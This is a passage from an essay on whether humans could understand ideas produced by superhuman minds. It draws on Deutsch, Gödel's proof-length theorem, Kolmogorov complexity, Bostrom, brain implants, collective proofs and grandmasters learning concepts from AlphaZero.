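Rule and Piantadosi also defend a bolder claim, that a universal mind with unlimited time and memory can express every concept. This claim doesn't depend on anyone following rules by hand. If the mind is a computation, they reason, then every concept is a computation too, and a universal mind with unlimited resources can express every computation. They are answering Fodor, who argued that learning can never increase the range of concepts a mind can express. Real minds have tight limits, but chunking lets them express ideas that would otherwise involve too many symbols at once.

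This is a better argument against cognitive closure than the one about pencil and paper, but people may be unable to find a concept even if they could express it. For example, every novel that anyone will ever write is already among the possible strings of letters, but that doesn't help a novelist write one. A superhuman teacher could solve this problem by supplying the chunks in the right order, as long as there weren't too many for a person to learn.

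### Whether explaining is universal too

Besides computation, Deutsch's argument depends on software. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a human intellect. On this view, an ape's hardware is nearly good enough for quantum theory, but the ape can't understand the theory because it lacks the right software. Humans have that software, which makes them universal explainers.

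But if software can make humans so different from apes when their hardware is so similar, better software might make some other mind just as different from humans. Deutsch thinks this is impossible because the ability to explain is fully general in any creature that has it. He concedes in the book that there might be levels of universality between an artificial intelligence and a universal explainer, but he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that they don't exist.

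Turing proved that universal machines are possible by describing one, but nobody has given a comparable proof for explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows how much work remains. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks behave by studying their internal parts, and they can succeed only if people can understand the concepts the networks use. The paper calls a machine's concepts "alien" if people could never learn them, even with great effort and good explanations.

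It then restates Deutsch's idea as a conjecture called Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of intelligences in some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The paper leaves the class for others to define and offers no argument that either version is true. Without a definition and a proof, the idea of a universal explainer rests only on an analogy with the universal computer.

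In a national survey, 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, at which people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from cases of brain damage, what they lack is background and a reason to acquire it. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work, and his own relatives, who quickly learned new languages when they were forced to migrate.

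Many people may well fail to understand something because they lack interest or preparation. But if every failure is explained this way, no failure can count as evidence of a limit, which makes it very hard to test the claim that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch also argues, as a point of method, that believing in things only superhumans could explain is as arbitrary as believing in the supernatural. He thinks anyone who accepts such things might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, which the Greeks used to explain winter. This is a good reason not to blame human limits whenever a problem is difficult. But something that superhumans can explain does have an explanation, so it isn't supernatural. Relativity, for example, is ordinary physics, even though Nagel's imaginary people, who never pass the mental age of nine, would need higher beings to explain it.

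### Proofs that would not fit in the universe

Even if a universal mind could reach every explanation in principle, some might be too long to reach in practice. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced a theorem about how much the length of a proof depends on the ideas available. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covers statements about individual numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds statements about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about sets of those sets, and so on.

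Gödel's theorem is that moving up one level shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount. For example, some theorem's shortest proof has *n* steps at the higher level but more than 10^*n* steps at the lower level. The same is true if 10^*n* is replaced by any other computable function of *n*. Buss gives the exact statement in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Gödel never published a proof, and the first publicly known one is in Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

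A simpler example of how such a gap can arise is the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols". (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros.) If a proof that short existed, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove it false by checking that proof, so it would contradict itself. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof that short exists and the statement is true.

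That argument took a few sentences, but it relies on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Peano arithmetic can still prove the statement through a finite check that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. The resulting proof has at least a googolplex symbols.

The logician George Boolos found an example closer to everyday reasoning. It uses a function *f* that grows extremely fast. *f*(1, *n*) is twice *n*, *f*(2, *n*) is 2 to the power *n*, and *f*(3, *n*) is a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and a tower of five already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. *f*(5, 5) is far larger.

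Now suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Anyone who has learned mathematical induction can see at once that *f*(5, 5) must have it. But first-order logic can't express statements about properties in general, so a first-order proof from these assumptions has to show that 2 has the property, then 3, and so on. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), such a proof without lemmas needs on the order of *f*(5, 5) steps, too many to write down in this universe. Lemmas would not help, because the one needed is a statement about properties. Second-order logic allows such statements, and the proof there is short.

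In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated theorem provers. The programs found a short proof, including the lemmas, once the researchers supplied suitable shorthand notation. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the provers finish in milliseconds when given just one definition, of what makes a property "inductive".

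At least in practice, these results count against Deutsch's claim that minds can differ only in speed and memory. A first-order reasoner could not finish Boolos's proof at any achievable speed, but one new concept makes the proof easy. A person who lacked such a concept would be much worse off than a slow thinker. But in this case a human had the concept, and human researchers had to give it to the machines.

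Gödel's speed-up theorem limits any mind that reasons within a fixed system, including a superhuman one. But people don't have to stay within one system, because logicians can write down the axioms for the next level and start using them. The theorem would separate people from superhuman minds only if those minds used a system that people could not state or had no good reason to trust.

### Descriptions that nobody can shorten

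A superhuman theory might also be too long for people to learn even in its shortest form. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The table for the box of twenty switches with a randomly wired lamp has high complexity, because no shorter rule generates it, so a program that prints it takes about a million bits.

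Most possible data resemble the table for that box. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits. Fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs are more than ten bits shorter than these strings, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

This limits every mind, including superhuman ones. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye infers that even a superintelligence would have to record subjects such as history, turbulence and ecology fact by fact. That goes too far, because the world is not a typical string of bits. Turbulent air, for example, follows equations that fit on a few lines, though it is hard to calculate what they imply.

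A superhuman mind might have a more efficient language, in which its theories were much shorter. Kolmogorov complexity limits how much this could help. If the mind stated a theory in a thousand bits of its own programming language, people could use the same thousand bits with an interpreter, which is a program that lets their own computers run that language. The human version is therefore longer by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every theory in that language.

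A pessimist can reply that the interpreter might be enormous. If a mind must already have learned a great deal for the theory to make sense, the interpreter might have to include all of that background. A theory that took at least a trillion bits to state would be far too long for one person to absorb in a lifetime, but a machine with enough memory could absorb it. A large group of people could still divide the theory among themselves if it were nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts could mostly be understood separately.

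There is also no general way to tell whether a theory is already as short as possible. If a program could calculate the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could use it to search for a string with a complexity of more than a trillion bits, and print the first one it found. That is a contradiction, because no short program can print a string that complex. If a superhuman mind gave people a huge theory, neither they nor the mind would therefore have a general method for ruling out a simpler version.

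### Processes with no shortcut

Some systems have very short descriptions but are still hard to predict. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. The calendar is reducible, because the day of the week a million days from now can be found without counting each day. Dividing a million by seven leaves a remainder of one, so the answer is the day after today's.

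Rule 110 has no such general shortcut. It can carry out any computation, so a shortcut that worked for every starting row would speed up every computation, and computer scientists have proved that some computations cannot be sped up much.

Irreducibility applies to superhuman minds too, and Wolfram expects that bigger brains won't overcome it. It mainly limits prediction. Anyone can understand Rule 110, but nobody can predict what a complicated row will look like after a billion steps without running the rule or finding a special pattern. A superhuman device that depended on an irreducible process could surprise its designer as much as its users.

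Raye adds a related limit, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out, for every possible program, whether its output has a given feature. Raye concludes that superintelligences could not in general understand one another. But the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program, and engineers usually try to build programs whose behaviour they can check.

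Wolfram thinks bigger brains would have a different advantage, which is that they could hold more concepts at once and notice analogies between distant fields. Concepts describe what he calls pockets of reducibility, the regularities in an irreducible system that let a mind predict what the system will do without following every step. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while a neural network can contain millions of clusters of activity that act somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name. A bigger brain might also control more things at the same time. People can fly helicopters, for example, but Wolfram notes that they never managed to control quadcopters until computers handled most of the control.

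Wolfram doesn't conclude that all the extra concepts would be beyond human understanding. In over four decades of designing a programming language, he has watched people learn to use functions that operate on other functions. They usually need to work through specific cases for months or years before they grasp the general idea, and can move up only one level of abstraction at a time. People now need only education to understand some ideas that once seemed abstruse. Wolfram also finds that most higher abstractions don't feel different in kind once he understands them.

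His experience suggests a soft limit, but the sample is biased. Humans designed every abstraction in his language, so it was unlikely to contain one that humans could not learn.

### Talents that no human has

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects some minds to be better than human ones in quality as well as speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define it as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

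Bostrom compares humans with other animals and also with each other. Some people lack one specific ability while the rest of their mind works normally. After certain kinds of brain damage, for example, people can still reason well, see a face clearly and describe its features, but cannot recognise whose it is, even if it is their spouse's. Recognising faces must therefore depend on specialised circuits as well as on general brainpower.

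There is no reason to expect that humans evolved every useful circuit of this kind. There may be talents no human has ever had, and a mind with one could outperform people even if it had no more computing power than a human brain. An idea might seem as obvious to that mind as a familiar face does to most people. Bostrom accepts that a person could in principle carry out any computation by hand, so his argument is about what people can do in practice.

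*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes such talents more plausible in machines. It argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field, and will not simply move up a single scale. A machine could therefore have a talent no human has and still make mistakes that few humans would make.

Deutsch would probably answer with the argument he gave Patel about missing abilities. A specialised part of the brain affects the rest by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the right signals and chemical changes could replace it. In Deutsch's example, a person born without whatever hardware love requires could feel love after receiving such a device. By the same reasoning, engineers could give people a talent that no human has had before.

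This answer rebuts the claim that aided understanding has a hard limit, provided that the talent is a computation and engineers can connect the device to a brain. But it concedes much of what Bostrom claims. Somebody who needs a new brain part to understand an idea could not have understood it with their old brain, and not simply because they lacked speed or memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, and so would not show that ordinary human intelligence is universal.

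People who lack a talent can sometimes get the same result in another way. For example, people who cannot recognise faces often identify their friends by voice, hair or walk, although this is slower and less reliable. Bostrom's missing talents would put an idea beyond unaided human understanding only if there were no other way to understand it, or if the other way took too long.

How long a detour takes can depend on how much a person has to consider at once. Suppose a superhuman mind has a talent for seeing how large numbers of variables interact, and each variable has two values. Nine variables give 512 cases, which a person could work through on paper in an afternoon. Fifty give about 10<sup>15</sup>, which would take about 36 million years at one case a second. The person would have to find a pattern that made most of the cases unnecessary, or learn one from a mind that could see it.

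## Writing, mathematics, teamwork and brain enhancement as aids to understanding

The last premise of the case for incomprehensible technology is that no teaching, tool or enhancement can enable people to understand the missing concepts. This is hard to assess because it covers aids that nobody has invented yet, but people can examine the aids they already have. Most of these get around working memory's limit of about four items, in different ways.

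### Paper, symbols, pictures and comparisons

Writing stores information that people can't hold in their heads. Few people can multiply 4,638 by 7,294 mentally, but a ten-year-old can do it on paper. The usual method takes sixteen single-digit multiplications and some addition. During each multiplication, the child has to think about only two digits and a number to carry, and everything else is on the paper.

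Computers can carry out the steps of a deduction as well as store them. Riegler (1998) calls the results "externalized deductions", which don't depend on anyone's short-term memory and can be very long. But someone who receives only the conclusion can no more explain it than the person in Searle's Chinese room can explain the Chinese replies they produce.

Good notation makes a theory shorter. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in twenty equations. Eighteen of them form six groups of three, and each group applies one law to the three directions of space. Vector notation uses one symbol for all three directions, which cuts the eighteen equations to six and the total to eight. Oliver Heaviside later eliminated some of the quantities and reduced the total to four. A student can then keep the whole theory in mind, for the same reason that chunking helps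 with a long string of letters. But the student has to learn vectors first, so some of the effort only moves earlier.

Diagrams let people use their eyes in place of their memory. Herbert Simon illustrated this with a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9. Nobody can reuse a number, and the first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people struggle to keep track of the threats. It becomes easy once somebody writes the numbers in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three does. The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses, and a player can see a threat at a glance. Diagrams don't always help this much, since the academics who lost track of five interacting variables in Halford's experiment were looking at graphs.

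Metaphors build on something a person already understands. Boudry and colleagues point out that people can also build one metaphor on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannon on a mountaintop firing a ball so fast that it keeps falling around the Earth. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could describe the atom as a tiny solar system with electrons for planets. Physics students still learn his model, find out where it fails, and move on to a better one. A metaphor can be wrong and still useful, as long as experiments or calculations eventually correct it.

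### Working out a shape that nobody can picture

The tesseract, or four-dimensional cube, is a small example of these aids working together. We can count its 16 corners and 32 edges by imagining a cube dragged along a fourth dimension, then use coordinates to check those counts and work out many of its other properties.

Two digits can label each corner of a square. The first is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and the second is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, so the corners are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A cube needs a third digit for front and back, and a tesseract needs a fourth. Each digit can be 0 or 1, so a tesseract has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners.

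An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one digit. The corner 0110, for example, has edges to 1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111. Four edges at each of 16 corners makes 64, but this counts every edge twice, once from each end, so there are 32.

The same method works for larger parts. Letting two digits vary and fixing the other two gives a square face. There are six ways to choose which digits vary and four ways to fix the rest, so there are 24 squares. Letting three digits vary gives 4 × 2 = 8 cubes, which bound the tesseract as six squares bound a cube.

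Pythagoras's theorem also extends to four dimensions. If the sides are one metre long, the longest diagonal is √2 metres in a square, √3 metres in a cube and √4, or two, metres in a tesseract.

Suppose somebody cuts the tesseract in half, at right angles to the diagonal from 0000 to 1111. The cut passes through every point whose four coordinates add up to 2, including six corners: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. Each of these corners is √2 metres from four of the others and two metres from the remaining one, in which every digit is different. The six points are therefore the corners of a regular octahedron, which looks like two square pyramids joined at the base. A person could hold a model of this slice, though nobody can picture the tesseract it came from.

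Anyone who has followed the method can now answer new questions, such as how many edges a five-dimensional cube has (32 × 5 ÷ 2 = 80), so they have done much more than memorise a list of facts. But the tesseract is an unusually easy case, because the fourth dimension follows the same rules as the other three. A superhuman concept might not extend anything that people already know.

### Quantum mechanics

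Boudry and colleagues test their view on quantum mechanics, which is a much harder subject.

Suppose a particle can reach a detector through either of two slits, and has a 1% chance of arriving when only one is open. When both are open, the chance can be anywhere from 0% to 4%, rather than the 2% that common sense suggests. Quantum mechanics assigns each route an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the chance of arrival. Here each slit's amplitude has a size of 0.1, since 0.1 squared is 1%. To find the chance with both slits open, physicists add the amplitudes and then square the total. Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but the simplest cases need only plus and minus signs. If the two amplitudes have the same sign, they add up to 0.2 and the chance is 4%. If they have opposite signs, they cancel and the particle never arrives, even though it could if only one slit were open.

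Anybody can check this arithmetic, and experiments agree with it. But nothing in ordinary life behaves like an amplitude, and physicists don't have to use amplitudes. They can put the same information into Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that some values can be negative. The physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics."

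Boudry and colleagues reply that people do get better at it. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and carefully calculate even trivial results, while an expert can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake, and can estimate an answer with a quick, rough calculation.

Much of this feel for the subject comes from experience with ordinary waves. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharply defined. Sound waves have a similar limit, which makes the principle less mysterious. A sound has to last for many vibrations to have a definite pitch, and a clap is too short.

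The experts' progress is evidence for a soft limit on intuitive understanding. But it doesn't show that everybody could get as far, since the people who become experts in quantum mechanics are probably those who find it least baffling. Boudry and colleagues accept that one day only a few people, and eventually nobody, may have an intuitive grasp of some theories, a prospect they compare to sinking deeper into a swamp.

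### Whether the aids could run out

The 2020 paper argues more broadly that aids to thought combine. Mathematics is more useful with writing, computers are more useful with mathematics, and any new aid can work with all the earlier ones. Ten aids allow 1,023 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, though most would be pointless. Nobody can say where the process will stop because the aids people will invent next are unknown.

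Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and would therefore never understand curved space-time or wave functions. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can only add, while humans with their tools are more like universal computers.

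This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know exactly where human understanding will end. But growth that never stops doesn't have to reach everything. Suppose each new aid extends human understanding by half as much as the one before. The total is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which grows forever without reaching 2. Now suppose the extensions shrink more slowly:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

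This total eventually passes every number, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10<sup>43</sup> terms to pass 100. Understanding isn't a single quantity, so the sums are only an illustration. But people whose understanding grew like either series would see progress continue and keep getting harder, and they could not tell from their own history whether their understanding had a limit.

The story about the aliens has a similar weakness, because it tests their pessimism only on physics that humans later mastered. If there are subjects that humans have never even noticed, a pessimist could have been right about those without anyone finding out.

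Existing aids also have to produce something a human brain can take in. X-ray film works because it turns X-rays into a picture, and coordinates work for a tesseract because they turn the shape into short strings of digits. The pessimist's case depends on the possibility that some concepts cannot be translated in this way. Nobody has found such a concept, but the success of existing translations does not rule it out.

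### Whether a group understands what no member does

Some theories are too long for one person, even with good notation and metaphors. The classification of finite simple groups is the best-known example in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. The rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group of 24, because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as molecules break down into atoms.

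The classification is a complete list of these atoms, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements. The list is short, but the original proof that it is complete takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Reading it at five pages a day would take over eight years. The essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes it as a proof that no one person has read.

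Dividing a theory among so many people causes problems. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FormaTheoria* that the mathematicians who worked on the classification of finite simple groups wrote at different times, used different definitions and often left out what their arguments depended on. One case remained unproved for more than two decades after the classification was announced, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a two-volume work in 2004. Other mathematicians later proved another case that the original proof had missed.

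A theory whose parts are known by different people can also be lost when those people die. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, died in 1992, and others who knew the proof well were growing old. Scientific American reported in 2015 that only a few people knew how the pieces fitted together. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had published an outline in 2011 as part of a plan to pass the theorem on to younger mathematicians. A small group is also writing a shorter, unified proof, which Nie and colleagues still described as a major undertaking in August 2026.

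In October 2026 the company Axiom released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result fills about 43.1 million lines of code. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. The mathematicians' shared understanding of why the theorem was true therefore contained a mistake.

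The computer-checked proof preserves the result if the experts die, but not their ability to explain it. Guu (2026) says in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that no one person can read and understand formal proofs this large without a substantial collective effort.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know or understand something in its own right. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) argue that any good account of how mathematicians know the classification of finite simple groups must be social. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what the mathematicians must be able to do as a group to count as understanding the proof.

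One reasonable test of whether a team understands something is whether its members can explain their parts to one another. A specialist in one kind of simple group can ask a colleague why another case is impossible, and follow the answer after enough study. By this test, the mathematicians understand the classification of finite simple groups, at least while enough of them are alive to explain it. Eight billion people who each did a few steps of a superhuman program by hand would fail the test, because none of them could say what their steps were for.

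A team can handle a theory much longer than any member could learn, but each explanation still has to make sense to the person who gives it and the person who receives it. Adding people therefore helps with long theories, but much less with a concept that no human can form, unless one of them finds a way to break it into simpler parts.

Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* suggests that only a "collective mind" that relies heavily on AI tools may fully understand the most sophisticated future proofs. If the machines understood a proof's central idea and the humans did not, the humans would be in the position that pessimists describe, even if the collective mind as a whole understood everything.

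### Kurzweil's extra neocortex

Ray Kurzweil proposes changing the brain itself. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made up of roughly 100 neurons. Some recognisers at the bottom respond to simple marks, such as the crossbar of a capital A. These send signals to recognisers for whole letters, which send signals to recognisers for words.

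Signals also travel down the hierarchy. Somebody who has read A, P, P and L expects an E, so the recogniser for APPLE makes the one for E easier to trigger, and even a smudged E will trigger it. Kurzweil thinks that recognisers much higher up respond to things like irony or beauty and work in the same way as those at the bottom.

His figures imply 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, nearly twice the 16 billion that Herculano-Houzel's method gives. At 100 neurons per recogniser, 16 billion neurons would be enough for only 160 million recognisers. The theory doesn't depend on the exact number, which is finite either way.

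Kurzweil wants to remove this limit by connecting the neocortex to computers. *This is what the world will look like In 2045* (Dillow and Krasnove, 2013) describes a 2013 talk in which he predicted that brains would have direct access to the cloud within a couple of decades. This would in effect extend the neocortex indefinitely. "Remember what happened the last time we expanded our neocortex?" he asked, referring to the growth of the frontal lobes in primates, which he credits with making humans human.

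The neocortex is probably less uniform than this account suggests, since its areas do different jobs. New recognisers would also start out blank, so a person who added a million of them would still have to learn something with them, as a child does, and connect it to what they already knew.

Kurzweil's question also supports the pessimist's argument. If extra neocortex gave humans concepts that other primates cannot form, the argument's second premise is true: a brain's capacity limits which concepts it can form. Anyone without a further expansion might then be unable to form some of the concepts it made possible, as other primates are with some of ours.

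### What brain implants can do

Brain implants in 2026 mainly restore lost abilities and are still a long way from Kurzweil's proposal. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a man with paralysed hands could type 90 characters a minute by imagining writing them with a pen. In 2023 Willett's group reported on a woman who could no longer speak clearly. A computer decoded her attempts at speech at 62 words a minute, but got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, at around 32 words a minute.

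At one bit per character and about six characters per word, including the space, these rates come to roughly 1.5, 6 and 3 bits a second, before allowing for errors. The company Neuralink measures speed by having people move a cursor to squares on a grid. If the grid has about a thousand squares, each correct choice carries 10 bits. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second, which on such a grid would be 48 correct choices a minute. All these rates are below the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for people using their hands and voices, so they are a huge gain for someone who is paralysed but no gain for someone who can already type.

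These devices carry information out of the brain, but a person who wants to understand more needs information to go in. The most successful implants that do this are cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve with about twenty electrodes and have enabled many deaf people to follow speech. They supply a sensation, and the person learns to interpret it. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancing thought. They recorded patterns of activity in the hippocampus when epilepsy patients remembered pictures correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients' memory scores rose by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories the patients were already forming, but gave them no knowledge they had not acquired through their senses.

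Adding a concept would require much more. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 16 million neurons in the cerebral cortex. More electrodes would help, but engineers would also have to know how a particular brain represents everything the new concept depends on. For example, a person can't understand inflation without the concept of a price, and nobody knows how to find either concept in a person's neurons, let alone add one.

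A fast link to a computer would not be enough for understanding either. If a machine did the thinking and sent back its conclusion, the user would receive it quickly and privately without necessarily understanding it. To understand it, they would need to make the machine's concepts part of their own thinking, so that they could use them on new problems.

### Who would end up on the far side

Engineers may overcome all these obstacles, and nothing known about the brain makes that impossible. If they do, the fourth premise would be false of anyone with the right enhancement, but it could still be true of everyone else, including people who declined the enhancement or died before it was available.

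Some people might not be able to afford brain enhancement. The technologist James Martin expected people with the best technology to become a new aristocracy. Kurzweil's reply to this kind of worry was that technologies tend to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years. At that rate, a $10 million operation would cost $10,000 a decade later, although the cost of surgery has not usually fallen as the cost of computers has.

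An enhanced brain's understanding might also not count as human understanding. If an artificial extension were nine times as large as the neocortex it was attached to and did nine-tenths of the thinking, a sceptic could say that the extension understood the new technology and had merely taken over a human's name and memories. In Stross's novel, people who enhance themselves enough to understand Economics 2.0 stop being people.

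Growing up is a more hopeful comparison. Adults have many concepts they lacked at the age of four, but few people would say that the child had been replaced. If enhancement were gradual and people kept their memories and concerns, it might be like a longer childhood. Vinge's exception for people who enhance themselves would then hold, and humans would have crossed the gap in much the same sense that children do.

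Enhanced people might also be good at teaching everyone else because they would remember what it was like not to understand, but that memory may not be enough. Adults remember being nine and still cannot teach general relativity to most nine-year-olds. An ordinary person who could understand an invention from an enhanced person's explanation would not need the enhancement. If no explanation worked, the gap in understanding would be between enhanced and ordinary people.

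## What chess and Go players have learned from stronger machines

Computers overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016. Professionals in both games now study with programs they cannot beat, and databases record their games. Researchers can therefore measure how much people learn from programs far stronger than any human.

### How far ahead the machines are

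Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. Somebody rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Rating lists for computers put Stockfish, a leading chess program, above 3,600. A difference of 718 points gives an expected score of 0.016, or about three draws and no wins in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because those lists rate programs on their games against each other and not against people.

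The programs' large lead over grandmasters doesn't show that they use ideas people lack, because some of it probably comes from search. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions a second, while grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network to choose moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games. The part of the lead that comes from search resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, and a person could learn every idea in a chess program without acquiring its speed.

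### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network of grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. This does not show that people could never learn what the deeper layers contain.

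In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and humans did not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

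To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a clearly worse line it had considered. They looked for a concept that scored higher at every step of the good line than at the same step of the bad one. In symbols, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

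Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the network's numbers at step *t* of the good line and the bad line. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this total small sets most of the weights to zero, which makes the concept simpler. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

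To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training improved the test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

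The second filter tested whether a concept was new. The researchers tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns in the network's activity, first using positions from human games and then from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Many of the other 983 concepts were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't mean they were beyond human understanding. But the first filter would also have removed any concept that no student could learn. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not what share of them.

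### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. They first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

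| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

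One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that Black's pawn had advanced, leaving the king less secure. Because of that advance, White could profitably give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, and without it White would have been losing.

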